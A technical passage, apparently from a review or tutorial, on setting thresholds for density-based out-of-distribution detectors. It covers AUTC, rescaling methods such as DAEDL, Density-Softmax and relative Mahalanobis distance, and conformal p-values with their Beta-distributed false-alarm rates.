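AUTC therefore measures only the gap between the average ID and OOD scores, not how much the scores overlap. Suppose one detector gives every ID input a score of 0.4 and every OOD input 0.6. A second detector gives a score of 1 to 20% of ID inputs and 40% of OOD inputs, and 0 to the rest. Both have an AUTC of 0.4, but the first has an AUROC of 100% and the second 60%.

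The paper tested AUTC on two detectors for CIFAR-10. ODIN slightly changes the image and rescales the network's outputs, then uses the softmax probabilities. SNGP combines a distance-preserving network with an approximate Gaussian process, which becomes less certain away from the training data. The last column gives the miss rate at a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images.

| Detector and OOD data | AUROC | AUTC (lower is better) | Misses at 5% false alarms |
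|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN, Tiny ImageNet | 99.11% | 33.57% | 4.30% |
| ODIN, LSUN | 97.89% | 35.21% | 11.40% |
| ODIN, SVHN | 89.90% | 40.41% | 50.92% |
| SNGP, Tiny ImageNet | 97.38% | 26.42% | 14.11% |
| SNGP, LSUN | 99.09% | 16.13% | 5.02% |
| SNGP, SVHN | 99.06% | 18.32% | 4.95% |

For ODIN, AUTC rises with the miss rate, but it can be misleading for comparing ODIN with SNGP. On Tiny ImageNet, SNGP has a clearly lower (better) AUTC, even though it misses more than three times as many OOD images as ODIN at the same false-alarm rate. Its AUTC is lower there because its ID scores average about 0.03, compared with 0.45 for ODIN.

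Log-densities don't lie between 0 and 1, so they have to be rescaled before computing AUTC, and the choice of rescaling affects the result. For the ten inputs above, a linear rescaling that sends −180 to 0 and −420 to 1 gives an AUTC of 0.34. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced ranks gives 0.31. A very steep S-shaped curve centred at −220 gives almost exactly 0.20, which is the average of the false-alarm and miss rates at a threshold of −220. All three rescalings keep the inputs in the same order, so the detector can make the same decisions with any of them.

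Even the linear rescaling is fragile if the most extreme scores set its range. If the lowest OOD score falls from −420 to −4,000, that input becomes easier to detect and the other nine scores don't change. But the wider range puts those nine closer together after rescaling, and AUTC worsens from 0.34 to 0.40.

The paper acknowledges that AUTC changes when the scores are transformed. It also recommends reporting both error rates at one fixed threshold, chosen from ID data or a separate OOD validation set and used for every test dataset. These error rates are more useful for deployment than AUTC because they show how a particular threshold performs. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) follows a similar protocol for detectors of machine-written text, choosing one threshold per detector on validation data from one collection and keeping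 it for two others.

### The same network with new OOD data

A threshold set on held-out ID inputs keeps its false-alarm rate whatever OOD inputs arrive, as long as the network, the fitted density and the ID data stay the same. This holds even if the Gaussian mixture fits poorly, because the same model scores the held-out inputs and the later ID inputs. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) notes the same for its own detector, where a less accurate model increases misses but not false alarms.

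Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, applied that detector to recordings of the brain's electrical activity. They aimed for a false-alarm rate of 1% on ID validation data, and the detector flagged 1.5% of ID test data. The test recordings came from different people, which may explain part of the excess. The detector accepted about 0.5% of OOD data with the wrong sampling rate.

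The miss rate, by contrast, depends on how far the OOD features are from the ID features. Suppose the OOD features in space A have the same Gaussian shape as the ID features but a different mean. With A's own threshold, the detector misses about 80% of OOD inputs if the means are 5 standard deviations apart, 11% at 10, and almost none at 15.

Real datasets differ just as widely. Guarrera and colleagues applied the Mahalanobis score to a Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and used one threshold for 19 OOD datasets. The miss rate was 12% for clip art, 16% for SVHN, 69% for photographs of places and 83% for photographs of objects and animals. Datasets whose network outputs were further from those of CIFAR-10 tended to have lower miss rates (correlation −0.72). A good result on SVHN is therefore weak evidence that a threshold will work on OOD inputs that look more like the training data.

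### The same network with shifted ID data

The false-alarm rate can change if the mix of categories changes, even when each category still looks the same. In the example with a common and a rare category, the rate rises from 5% to about 24% if the rare category grows from a tenth of the inputs to half. If the rare category disappears, the rate falls to 0.1%.

Guarrera and colleagues simulated this effect 100,000 times on CIFAR-10 with randomly chosen mixes. The false-alarm rate varied more widely around its 5% target as the test-time mix differed more from the original, but the typical change was only about one percentage point.

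It stayed small because the overall rate is a weighted average of the category rates. With the score based on the largest output, the overall rate must therefore stay between 2.5% and 8.8%. For their ImageNet network, it could be as high as 27.1%. Guarrera and colleagues also warn that an attacker could send many inputs from the categories with the highest rates to hide the real detections among false alarms.

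If the inputs themselves change, the category rates give no such limit. Healthy cells in the liver study varied in how much glycogen (stored sugar) they contained, and Graf and colleagues attribute the difference in false alarms between their validation and test sets to this variation. In a later drug trial, their detector flagged some healthy tissue as OOD because its cells had little glycogen, unlike most of the training data.

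Whether these count as false alarms depends on the definition of OOD. Under the wider definition, which concerns the distribution of the inputs, the detector was right to flag the unusual cells. For a pathologist looking for disease, those flags are still unnecessary alarms. Measuring the false-alarm rate on new data therefore requires deciding which changes the detector should tolerate.

One precaution is to record the conditions under which a threshold is valid and withhold a verdict outside them. *Doctor Trigger* (Lee, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this when checking whether a published photograph of a face has been altered. The system compares scores with thresholds set for particular kinds of processing, such as compression or resizing, and returns "unavailable" for any unsupported kind, whatever the scores are. Its scores aren't feature densities, but the precaution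 would work for those too. The precaution requires knowing how the image was processed, and in the paper's experiments the system is given this information.

### A new network, layer or fit

After retraining, a change of layer or a new fit, the old threshold no longer corresponds to any known false-alarm rate. The change doesn't have to be large. Suppose retraining changes nothing in space A except the scale of the features, and the user refits the density but keeps the old threshold:

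| Change in feature scale | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 3% smaller | 0.6% |
| none | 5% |
| 1% larger | 9% |
| 3% larger | 23% |
| 10% larger | 92% |

AUROC is the same in every row, so it gives no warning.

Differences between real networks can be much larger. In the experiment by Mukhoti and colleagues described in the previous section, the network trained on all of the data had an average CIFAR-10 test score almost 1,000 nats higher than the network trained on a fifth of it. A threshold set for the second network would be far too low for the first.

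Refitting the density can have a similar effect even when the network stays the same, for example if the new fit uses a different jitter or software library.

A threshold may not transfer even between scores with the same range. ODIN and SNGP both produced scores between 0 and 1 for networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 images. A sensible threshold for ODIN was about 0.55, but SNGP gave the OOD images from Tiny ImageNet an average score of only 0.50.

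Retraining can also change which detector works best. Tajwar and colleagues compared ODIN with the Mahalanobis score on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, using the same network architecture throughout. The Mahalanobis score had the higher AUROC on 12 pairs when they trained on the full ID data, but on only 3 when they used a tenth of it. They attribute its decline to the difficulty of estimating a covariance matrix from so few examples.

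## Which rescalings make density scores comparable?

Subtracting a constant from every score can give two detectors the same average ID score, and dividing by another constant can give them the same spread. These steps, like any strictly increasing function of the score, leave the ranking of the inputs unchanged. Rescaling may let a threshold carry over from one detector to the other, allow scores from several layers to be added, or turn a density into a multiplier for a network's confidence. But because the ranking stays the same, it can't improve how well the score separates ID from OOD inputs. To change the ranking, a method must use additional information, such as a second density, or treat very high scores as suspicious too.

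### Scaling between the training extremes

Yoon and Kim (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, introduced a method called DAEDL that maps the log-density to the range from 0 to 1:

s(z) = clip[(log q(z) − L) / (H − L)].

L and H are the lowest and highest log-densities among the training inputs, and the clip function replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. DAEDL fits the density with GDA, as DDU does. It then multiplies the network's logits (its outputs before they become probabilities) by s(z). If s(z) is 0, every category gets the same probability.

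Adding a constant to all log-densities shifts L and H by the same amount, so the constant cancels in the scaled score. For a single Gaussian, scaling removes the d log 2π term, the log-determinant, and the effect of any change of units. Spaces A and B, whose raw scores differ by 1,179 nats, therefore give identical scaled scores.

With ideal Gaussian features, the scaling works reasonably well even between spaces with different numbers of dimensions. For 50,000 training inputs in space A, L is about −799 and H is about −665. The average ID input gets a scaled score of 0.54, and a threshold of 0.34 flags 5% of ID inputs. The same threshold flags about 7% of ID inputs in space C, which has four times as many features.

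But L and H each depend on a single training input. Suppose one corrupted training image in space A has a squared distance M of 5,000. L then drops to −2,970, and the average ID input's scaled score rises to 0.97. An OOD input with M = 1,000, which would have scored 0 before because it lies below the old minimum, now scores 0.87. Its logits therefore keep most of their size, and the network stays almost as confident as it was without the density. Heavy-tailed features, like those of SwinV2-B, make such extreme training inputs more likely.

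Clipping also prevents the scaled score from ranking inputs whose raw scores fall below the lowest training score. In space A, for example, inputs with M = 700 and M = 7,000 both score 0. Yoon and Kim describe the method's uncertainty as proportional to an input's distance from the training data, but that uncertainty is constant for all inputs below the lowest training score.

Some ID inputs also fall below the training minimum, because a fitted density tends to be higher on its training inputs than on new ones. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, about 11% of new ID images would score 0. Taking L and H from held-out images would avoid this.

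Yoon and Kim tested DAEDL on CIFAR-10 with SVHN as the OOD data. With ID images as the positives, DAEDL reached an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) of 85.50%, against 78.87% for the evidential network it builds on. Much of the gain came from other changes. Adding the density raised AUPR from 80.39% to 85.02% without spectral normalisation, but only from 84.53% to 85.50% with it, which is within the variation between training runs. These figures are based on the network's confidence after multiplication by s(z), so they are little evidence of how the scaled density performs alone.

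### Quantiles instead of extremes

Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, replace the two extremes with quantiles, which a few odd training inputs can barely move. Their system finds vehicles, pedestrians and other objects in three dimensions, and it computes a vector of 256 features for each candidate object. They fit a normalising flow to the features of each category and rescale the log-density in two steps:

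s(z) = clip[(log q(z) − Q₀.₁) / (Q₉₉.₉ − Q₀.₁)],

t(z) = (s(z) − m) / v.

Q₀.₁ and Q₉₉.₉ are the values below which 0.1% and 99.9% of the training log-densities fall. The mean m and standard deviation v come from a separate calibration set.

Without clipping, the second step would cancel the first, because standardising removes any earlier shift or change of scale. The quantiles therefore matter mainly because they limit the result. With 256 Gaussian features, t(z) stays between about −3.3 and 2.8 for any input. These limits are useful when t(z) is used to adjust confidence, because one extreme density can't cause an extreme correction. They make t(z) less suitable for OOD detection, because all very unusual inputs get the same score.

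Rescaling scores with each category's own quantiles, mean and standard deviation offsets the differences between categories that a single threshold can't handle. It can also change how inputs from different categories rank against each other.

Beemelmanns and colleagues tested how well the detector's confidence matched the share of correct detections. They measured this with D-ECE, the average gap between the two over 25 ranges of confidence. They corrupted the test data in ten ways, at three levels of severity, and compared ordinary calibration with versions that also use t(z). For each sensor, the table gives the D-ECE of the best density-aware calibrator and of the same calibrator without the density.

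| Calibration, separate for each category | Camera | Lidar |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.04% | 22.49% |
| Ordinary | 7.45% | 7.04% |
| With a Gaussian mixture density | 7.43% | 7.00% |
| With a normalising-flow density | 7.21% | 6.78% |

Ordinary calibration accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The flow reduces the remaining error by about 0.2 percentage points, and the Gaussian mixture by less than 0.05. In another test, the researchers trained and calibrated the camera system on scenes from Boston and tested it in Singapore. The flow helped more there, lowering the error from 5.14% to 3.65%.

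The density also made a large difference when a single calibrator served all categories. For lidar, the error on corrupted data fell from 15.69% to 9.97%. But it fell almost as much on uncorrupted data, from 9.90% to 5.22%, so recognising unfamiliar inputs can't be the main reason for the improvement. None of these tests measures whether a threshold on t(z) keeps its false-alarm rate on another network.

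### Dividing by the largest likelihood

Bui and Liu (2024), in *Density-Softmax*, also multiply the logits by a rescaled density, but they use the density itself instead of its logarithm:

r(z) = q(z) / max q = exp(log q(z) − H),

where H is again the highest training log-density. Subtracting H cancels any constant, so spaces A and B again give the same values. The spread of the log-densities remains, and the exponential function magnifies it enormously.

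Space A shows how much this matters. With 50,000 Gaussian training inputs:

1. M averages 512 and has a standard deviation of 32.
2. The smallest of the 50,000 values is typically about 389.
3. The highest training log-density therefore lies (512 − 389)/2, or about 62 nats, above the average.
4. An average ID input gets r = e⁻⁶², or about 10⁻²⁷.

Multiplying the logits by 10⁻²⁷ gives every category practically the same probability, so the network would treat almost every ID input as completely unfamiliar. The problem gets worse with more features. In space C, the average ID input lies about 129 nats below the maximum, whereas with only two features it lies just 1 nat below and gets r = 0.37.

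Bui and Liu prove that the method leaves predictions unchanged for inputs close to the training data, where they assume that r approaches 1. For Gaussian features in many dimensions, that assumption fails even for the training inputs, except the few with the highest densities.

Yet on CIFAR-10, with a Wide-ResNet-28-10, their method reduced the calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) from 0.023 to 0.010, and on corrupted images from 0.153 to 0.060. Part of the gain came from a training penalty that limits how strongly the features react to small changes in the image. Without the penalty, the errors were 0.015 and 0.086, still clearly lower than the ordinary network's.

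Two things could reconcile these results with the calculation. Bui and Liu retrain the classifier's last layer after rescaling the density, so its weights can grow to offset small values of r, though hardly by a factor of 10²⁷. Their flow may also fit the features loosely. If its variances are much larger than the real ones in most directions, its log-densities vary far less than a well-fitted Gaussian's would. The method would then depend on the loose fit, and a better fit could make it fail.

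The demonstration code also exponentiates each log-density before dividing. In space C, even the highest training density would round to zero, so the code would divide zero by zero. Subtracting H from each log-density before exponentiating avoids this.

### Certainty budgets

Posterior Network and its successor, Natural Posterior Network, both by Charpentier and colleagues, turn the density into a number of imaginary observations:

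n(z) = B · q(z).

A high n(z) means the prediction is based on plenty of evidence, while a low n(z) moves the prediction closer to a prior guess. In Posterior Network, B is the number of training examples in a category. Natural Posterior Network instead sets B to a "certainty budget" that grows exponentially with the number of feature dimensions, because densities tend to shrink exponentially as dimensions increase.

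A budget of (2π)^(d/2) would cancel the d log 2π term, but an average ID input in space A would then get only e⁻²⁵⁶ observations, because M also grows with d. A budget of (2πe)^(d/2) would raise this to 1. In space B, which has the same d, that budget gives e¹¹⁷⁹ observations, because a budget that depends only on the dimension can't correct for the log-determinant.

The budget doesn't reduce the spread either. In space A, a change of one standard deviation in the score changes n(z) by a factor of e¹⁶, or about nine million. With 16 features the factor is 17, which is one reason to use such a budget only in small feature spaces. Both networks also learn the features and the density together, so training can adjust the scale of the features to the budget. This isn't possible when the density is fitted to a network that has already been trained.

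The evidence on these networks is mixed and doesn't isolate the effect of the budget. Bui and Liu found that Natural Posterior Network was less accurate than an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 (92.8% against 96.0%) and had a higher calibration error (0.041 against 0.023). But its calibration error was lower on corrupted images (0.121 against 0.153). Yoon and Kim list an AUPR of 80.21% for Posterior Network on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, about five points below DAEDL.

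### Standard scores and sums over layers

A standard score, or z-score, subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation. For a given set of ID inputs, this removes any shift or change of scale and lets scores from different layers contribute equally to a sum.

In *Learning Densities in Feature Space for Reliable Segmentation of Indoor Scenes*, Marchal, Moraldo and colleagues (2019) tried to separate furniture and people from the walls and floors of a room. They fitted a normalising flow to the features of empty background at several layers of a network. The raw log-densities couldn't be added because the layers differed in dimension and in how widely their features spread. So they subtracted each layer's average training score, then standardised the result with a mean and standard deviation from a small validation set.

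They combined the standardised layers in three ways. A logistic regression, a simple classifier that learned how to weight the layers, worked much better than marking a pixel as foreground when it was unlikely under at least one layer, or only when it was unlikely under all of them. The classifier needed 25 new images with labelled foreground. Putting the layers on one scale therefore didn't determine how much weight each should get.

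Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, standardise squared Mahalanobis distances, in which a higher value means a less familiar input. They divide a network into four branches and add up the results within each one:

S_b(x) = Σ (M_l(x) − m_l) / v_l,

where the sum runs over the layers l in branch b, and m_l and v_l are the mean and standard deviation of M_l on the training data. For Gaussian features, M has a standard deviation of √(2d). In an unstandardised sum of two independent layers with 128 and 512 features, the larger layer would account for 80% of the variance.

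For their main test, they trained a ResNet-18 to recognise fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays of patients without medical devices, and used X-rays with pacemakers as OOD data. AUROC was 57.1% at the last hidden layer and 64.5% for an unstandardised sum over layers. The four branches reached 61.9%, 66.2%, 69.6% and 76.1%. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of standardisation, because each branch contains fewer layers than the full sum. Choosing the best branch requires OOD examples, and in their tests with artificial marks on the scans, the best depth differed between a grey square and a white ring.

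A sum of z-scores usually doesn't have a standard deviation of 1. If a branch adds up ten layers, its standard deviation is about 3.2 when the layers are independent and 10 when they always agree. The branches therefore need separate thresholds or another round of standardisation. Anthony and Kamnitsas set thresholds for the four branches by searching for values that worked well on their two OOD tasks, pacemakers and patients of a sex missing from the training data. Together, the four detectors reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on ID and OOD scans) of 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for an optimised weighted sum. They describe this as an upper bound, since a deployed detector wouldn't have those OOD scans.

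Standardising scores with the training mean and standard deviation also keeps the bias that comes from fitting the model to the training data. In the CIFAR-10 example with 640 Gaussian features, the average new ID image lies 2.8 training standard deviations further from its category mean than the average training image. Computing the mean and standard deviation on a calibration set, as Beemelmanns and colleagues do, removes this bias.

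Dividing the log-density by d corrects the average score but not the spread. The per-feature score averages −1.42 in both spaces A and C, but its standard deviation is 0.031 in A and 0.016 in C, because the standard deviation of the total score grows with √d instead of d. A threshold that flags 5% in A would flag almost nothing in C.

### Why equal z-scores can mean different false-alarm rates

A mean and a standard deviation don't determine how many inputs lie far out in the tail. The next table gives the share of ID inputs that a detector flags at the same z-score threshold in three cases: two Gaussian features, where the scores follow an exponential distribution; space A; and the earlier example with a common category and a rare, more widely spread one.

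| Threshold | Two features | Space A | Common and rare category |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 5.0% | 2.6% | 5.5% |
| −3 | 1.8% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| −4 | 0.7% | 0.01% | 0.05% |

At a threshold of −3, the false-alarm rate is about eight times as high in the two-feature space as in space A, even though the Gaussian fits perfectly in both. In the third situation, nearly all false alarms come from the rare category. The detector flags about 10% of that category at −3.

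The differences get larger further into the tail, where a user who wants few false alarms has to set the threshold. Min-max and quantile scaling have the same weakness, because they also adjust only two numbers. Ranks and p-values adapt to the whole distribution.

### Ratios of two densities

Le Lan and Dinh proposed using a likelihood ratio, which compares the ID density p(z) with a background density b(z). It is the only approach here that removes the effect of nonlinear changes of coordinates.

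The proof is short. Let y = T(z) be an invertible, differentiable change of coordinates with the local stretching factor J(z). The change divides both densities by J(z), which cancels in the ratio:

p_new(y) / b_new(y) = [p(z) / J(z)] / [b(z) / J(z)] = p(z) / b(z).

The proof assumes that the same rule converts both densities. Fitting new Gaussians after a nonlinear map generally doesn't produce converted versions of the old densities, so the ratio can change. Refitting after an invertible linear map leaves the ratio unchanged, as long as no fixed jitter is added to the covariance.

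Unlike a single density, the ratio can also be converted into a probability that an input is OOD. If 1% of inputs are OOD and they follow b, an input is more likely OOD than ID when p(z)/b(z) is below 1/99, a log-ratio of −4.6. This threshold holds in every feature space, but it fails if the background b doesn't describe the OOD inputs, and usually nobody knows whether it does.

Even with a correct ratio, ID scores can have different ranges in different spaces. Suppose the background has twice the ID variance in every direction. The average log-ratio of ID inputs is then 49 with 512 features and 198 with 2,048. The larger average reflects real evidence, because more features make it easier to tell the two distributions apart. But a threshold set to flag 5% of ID inputs in one space would not flag 5% in the other.

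### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, use the whole training set as the background. They fit one extra Gaussian to all training features without regard to category, with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀. The relative distance to category k is

R_k(z) = M_k(z) − M₀(z),

where M_k uses the category's mean and the shared covariance Σ, and M₀ uses μ₀ and Σ₀. The score is minus the smallest R_k.

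The full log-ratio of the two Gaussians is

−½ [M_k − M₀ + log det Σ − log det Σ₀].

The d log 2π terms cancel. Relative Mahalanobis also leaves out the two log-determinants and the factor of ½. As with the ordinary Mahalanobis score under a shared covariance, this shifts and rescales the scores without changing their ranking, so the threshold of −4.6 no longer applies.

Leaving out the log-determinants puts the averages on a common scale. On the training data, the distance to an input's own category and the distance to the overall Gaussian both average d, so their difference averages zero in every feature space. With the log-determinants included, the average would depend on how well separated the categories are. It would be 21 nats, for example, for ten categories whose means vary 99 times as much as the features within a category, in each of nine directions.

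The subtraction also removes the contribution of directions in which the category means don't differ. Σ₀ equals Σ plus the covariance of the category means, and the means of C categories differ in at most C − 1 directions. If the coordinates are first transformed so that Σ has a variance of 1 in every direction, M_k and M₀ contain the same terms in all the remaining directions, and these terms cancel.

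With ten categories and 512 features, the relative distance therefore depends on only nine directions. If the categories are well separated, its standard deviation for ID inputs is about 4, compared with 32 for M. This smaller spread can make a small difference between ID and OOD inputs detectable if the difference lies in those nine directions. Using the relative distance also removes most of the extra distance that errors in the fitted covariance add to new ID inputs.

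The method discards any evidence in the other 503 directions. If an input lies 30 standard deviations from every category in one of them, M_k and M₀ both increase by 900, so its relative distance doesn't change. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance would easily flag this input.

Ren and colleagues tested the method on OOD inputs that resemble the training data, including CIFAR-10 images for a network trained on CIFAR-100, user requests outside the known topics, and DNA sequences from unfamiliar bacteria. AUROC improved by up to 15 percentage points, with the largest gain on DNA. The nine or so directions that separate the categories are most likely to matter when OOD inputs resemble the training data. The results don't show that the method is safer for inputs that look nothing like the training data.

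### Typicality: flagging scores that are too high

For a single input, the typicality test mentioned earlier computes

T(z) = |log q(z) − m|,

where m is the average log-density on ID data, and it flags the input if T is large. Subtracting m cancels every constant shift, but the spread still grows with √(d/2), so the threshold depends on the dimension unless T is also divided by the standard deviation. Unlike a z-score, T isn't an increasing or decreasing function of the density, so it can change the ranking.

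Bomatter and Gouk compared it with the raw log-density on their brain recordings. They fitted a generative model to the recordings themselves, not to the features of a classifier, and then altered the test recordings in controlled ways. The figures are AUROC:

| Alteration | Log-density | Typicality |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies above 15 Hz filtered out | 1.6% | 97.5% |
| Frequencies above 30 Hz filtered out | 24.6% | 64.9% |
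| Sampling rate doubled | 14.3% | 81.6% |
| Frequencies below 2 Hz filtered out | 47.5% | 50.4% |
| All channels shuffled | 82.3% | 72.6% |
| Different reference electrode | 95.0% | 93.7% |

An AUROC of 1.6% means the altered recordings almost always had a higher density than the originals. Filtering leaves a smoother signal, which can have a high density much as an input at the centre of space A has a higher density than nearly all real ID inputs. Typicality corrects this failure. However, it does worse than density when the alteration lowers the density, as shuffling the channels usually does, because it also gives high values to ID recordings with unusually high densities.

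In space A, flagging high scores as well as low ones makes the test miss more low-scoring OOD inputs. If the test still flags 5% of ID inputs in total, nearly half of its false alarms are high scores, so its lower limit moves from −753 to −758. For OOD inputs whose mean lies 10 standard deviations away, the miss rate rises from 11% to about 16%.

Bomatter and Gouk also tested density of state estimation, which fits smooth one-dimensional densities to the log-density and two related quantities on ID data, then flags inputs with rare values. Unlike a simple distance from the average, this method can adapt to skewed or two-peaked scores. It performed about as well as typicality for most alterations and better for the changed reference electrode, at 98.7%.

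### The methods compared

In the table, s is the log-density, L and H are its lowest and highest values on the training data, and m and v are its mean and standard deviation on ID data.

| Method | Formula | What it removes | What remains | Effect on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max scaling (DAEDL) | (s − L)/(H − L), clipped | Shift and scale | Dependence on two training inputs, tail shape | Ties below L and above H |
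| Quantile scaling, then z-score (Query2Uncertainty) | (s − Q₀.₁)/(Q₉₉.₉ − Q₀.₁), clipped and standardised | Shift and scale, separately for each category | Tail shape | Ties at both ends; order can change between categories |
| Largest likelihood (Density-Softmax) | exp(s − H) | Shift | Spread, which grows with √d | None |
| Certainty budget | B · exp(s), with B set by d | Part of the dependence on d | Log-determinant and spread | None for a fixed budget |
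| z-score | (s − m)/v | Shift and scale | Tail shape | None for one layer; a sum over layers can change it |
| Likelihood ratio | log p − log b | Choice of coordinates | Choice of background, dependence on d | Can change it |
| Relative Mahalanobis | M_k − M₀ | Units, average level, directions shared by all categories | Number and separation of categories | Can change it |
| Typicality | \|s − m\| | Shift | Spread, which grows with √d | Can change it |

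## How can a threshold be set for a chosen false-alarm rate?

A threshold with a known false-alarm rate has to come from the scores of held-out ID inputs. The Gaussian formulas gave −753.4 for space A, but only because its features are Gaussian by construction. For a real network, the steps are:

1. Freeze everything that affects a score: the network, the layer, the preprocessing, the fitted mixture with its jitter, and the scoring software.
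2. Score a calibration set, which consists of ID inputs that played no part in training the network, fitting the density or choosing settings such as the number of components. (Training inputs score too high to serve for this.)
3. Sort the scores and take a low quantile. For a false-alarm rate of 5% and 1,000 calibration inputs, the threshold is the 50th-lowest score. The detector flags any input that scores below it.
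4. Measure the false-alarm rate on further ID inputs, preferably collected under the conditions in which the detector will work.
5. Start again from step 2 if any frozen part changes.

A threshold no longer has a known false-alarm rate if the density is later refit on all the data, including the calibration set. Refitting changes the density, which was supposed to stay frozen, and turns the calibration inputs into training inputs.

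### Why the batch itself can't supply the quantile

A common shortcut is to set the threshold at a quantile of the scores of the same inputs being tested. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* does this in a tutorial on the spectra of quasars, the very bright centres of some distant galaxies. It fits a Gaussian mixture to eight principal components, scores 1,000 spectra and flags the 1% with the lowest log-density, which gives a threshold of −25.32.

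As the textbook points out, this method always flags the same share of a batch, here ten of 1,000 spectra. If all 1,000 are ordinary, all ten flags are false alarms, and if 100 are unusual, the method misses at least 90 of them. The method is fine for an astronomer who has time to examine ten spectra and wants the oddest, but it doesn't control the false-alarm rate, which depends on how many OOD inputs are in the batch.

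### Conformal p-values

The quantile rule can also be written as a p-value, which makes it easier to prove what the rule guarantees. For a new input with score s and a calibration set of n inputs, the conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or below s) / (n + 1).

A low p-value means that few calibration inputs look as unfamiliar as the new one. If the calibration set is the five ID scores from the first section (−180, −190, −200, −215 and −250), a new input with a score of −240 has one calibration score below it, so its p-value is 2/6, or 0.33. Even an input with a score of −4,000 gets 1/6, the lowest p-value possible with five calibration inputs. A detector that flags inputs with p ≤ 5% needs at least 19 calibration inputs to flag anything, and one that uses 1% needs at least 99.

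The guarantee requires the calibration inputs and the new ID input to be exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. The proof is short if no two scores are equal:

1. Put the new input's score together with the n calibration scores and sort all n + 1 from lowest to highest.
2. Since every order is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1.
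3. Its p-value is its rank divided by n + 1.
4. The p-value is therefore at most α with probability ℓ/(n + 1), where ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down. This is never more than α.

Ties can only raise the p-value, so they make false alarms rarer. Flagging inputs with p ≤ α is the same as flagging those that score below the ℓ-th lowest calibration score, as in step 3 above.

A poorly fitted density doesn't raise the false-alarm rate, because the proof doesn't use it. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) applies the proof to any detector that gives each input a number, including one whose inner workings are unknown.

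The p-value depends only on how the scores rank, so a strictly increasing rescaling leaves every p-value and decision unchanged. Spaces A and B, for example, give identical p-values. Standardising the scores before calibration therefore doesn't change a single detector's decisions. Unlike z-scores, p-values also correct for differences in tail shape, so a p-value threshold has the same target false-alarm rate in every space.

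Clipping is not strictly increasing, and it can disable the detector. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, min-max scaling gave about 11% of new ID images a score of 0. If the calibration set contains the same share of zeros, no p-value can fall below about 11%, so a detector with a 5% false-alarm target never flags anything. Calibration should use the unclipped log-density.

P-values put different scores on one scale, so they are also useful for combining detectors. Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, convert up to 24 scores per image to ranks before adding them, so that scores with large values don't dominate the sum. The combined score needs its own calibration because the individual scores are correlated.

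### The false-alarm rate for one calibration set

The guarantee of at most 5% false alarms holds only on average over possible calibration sets, and a user has just one. If the lowest scores in that set happen to be a little too high, the threshold will also be too high, and the detector will raise too many false alarms for as long as that threshold is in use.

If scores have no ties, the realised false-alarm rate exactly follows a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ. This is because the share of the ID distribution below each ID score is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the false-alarm rate is the ℓ-th smallest of n such shares. The table gives the range that contains the false-alarm rate for 90% of calibration sets.

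| Calibration inputs | Target 5% | Target 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0% to 8.9% | 0.05% to 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.9% to 6.2% | 0.5% to 1.6% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% to 5.4% | 0.8% to 1.2% |

Bates and colleagues note that the relative error shrinks roughly as 1/√(nα), where n is the number of calibration inputs and α is the target false-alarm rate. A 1% target therefore needs about five times as many calibration inputs as a 5% target for the same relative error.

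The check in step 4 has its own sampling error. If the target is 5% and the calibration and check sets each contain 1,000 inputs, the measured rate can easily fall anywhere from about 3.4% to 6.7% even when nothing is wrong. A measured rate of 6% is therefore no reason to move the threshold, but 10% would suggest that the two sets differ or that the code has changed.

Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, confirmed on real images that the false-alarm rate follows the Beta distribution across calibration sets. They divided SVHN's more than 530,000 extra digit images into 53 calibration sets of 10,000. For each set, they chose a threshold for a 10% false-alarm rate and measured the actual rate on all the remaining images. The 53 rates closely matched the predicted distribution, which has a standard deviation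 of 0.3 percentage points.

The paper's printed p-value formula seems to be reversed. It counts the calibration scores at or below the new score, but the paper's scores are higher for OOD inputs, so the most unusual inputs would get the highest p-values. The formula should count the calibration scores at or above the new score.

The same sampling error affects published benchmarks, because they estimate false-alarm rates from a finite test set. Novello and colleagues recalculated AUROC using an upper bound on the false-alarm rate that holds with 99% confidence. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and OOD images similar to its training data, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score fell from 86.7% to 85.5%, and that of a nearest-neighbour score fell from 90.7% to 89.7%. Most of the other methods also lost one or two points. Competing methods often differ by less than that, but the correction lowers all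 of them by similar amounts, so their ranking changes less than the size of the correction suggests.

### A guarantee for the calibration set at hand

A user can choose a slightly lower threshold to reduce the risk that an unlucky calibration set leads to too many false alarms. Reehorst and Schniter pick the threshold so that the false-alarm rate is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ, for user-chosen α and δ. Their algorithm finds the largest rank ℓ at which at most δ of the Beta distribution's probability lies above α. The next table applies this to α = 5% and δ = 10%.

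| Calibration inputs | Rank for a 5% average | Rank for at most 5% with 90% confidence | Average false-alarm rate at the lower rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5th lowest | 2nd lowest | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 50th lowest | 41st lowest | 4.1% |
| 10,000 | 500th lowest | 472nd lowest | 4.7% |

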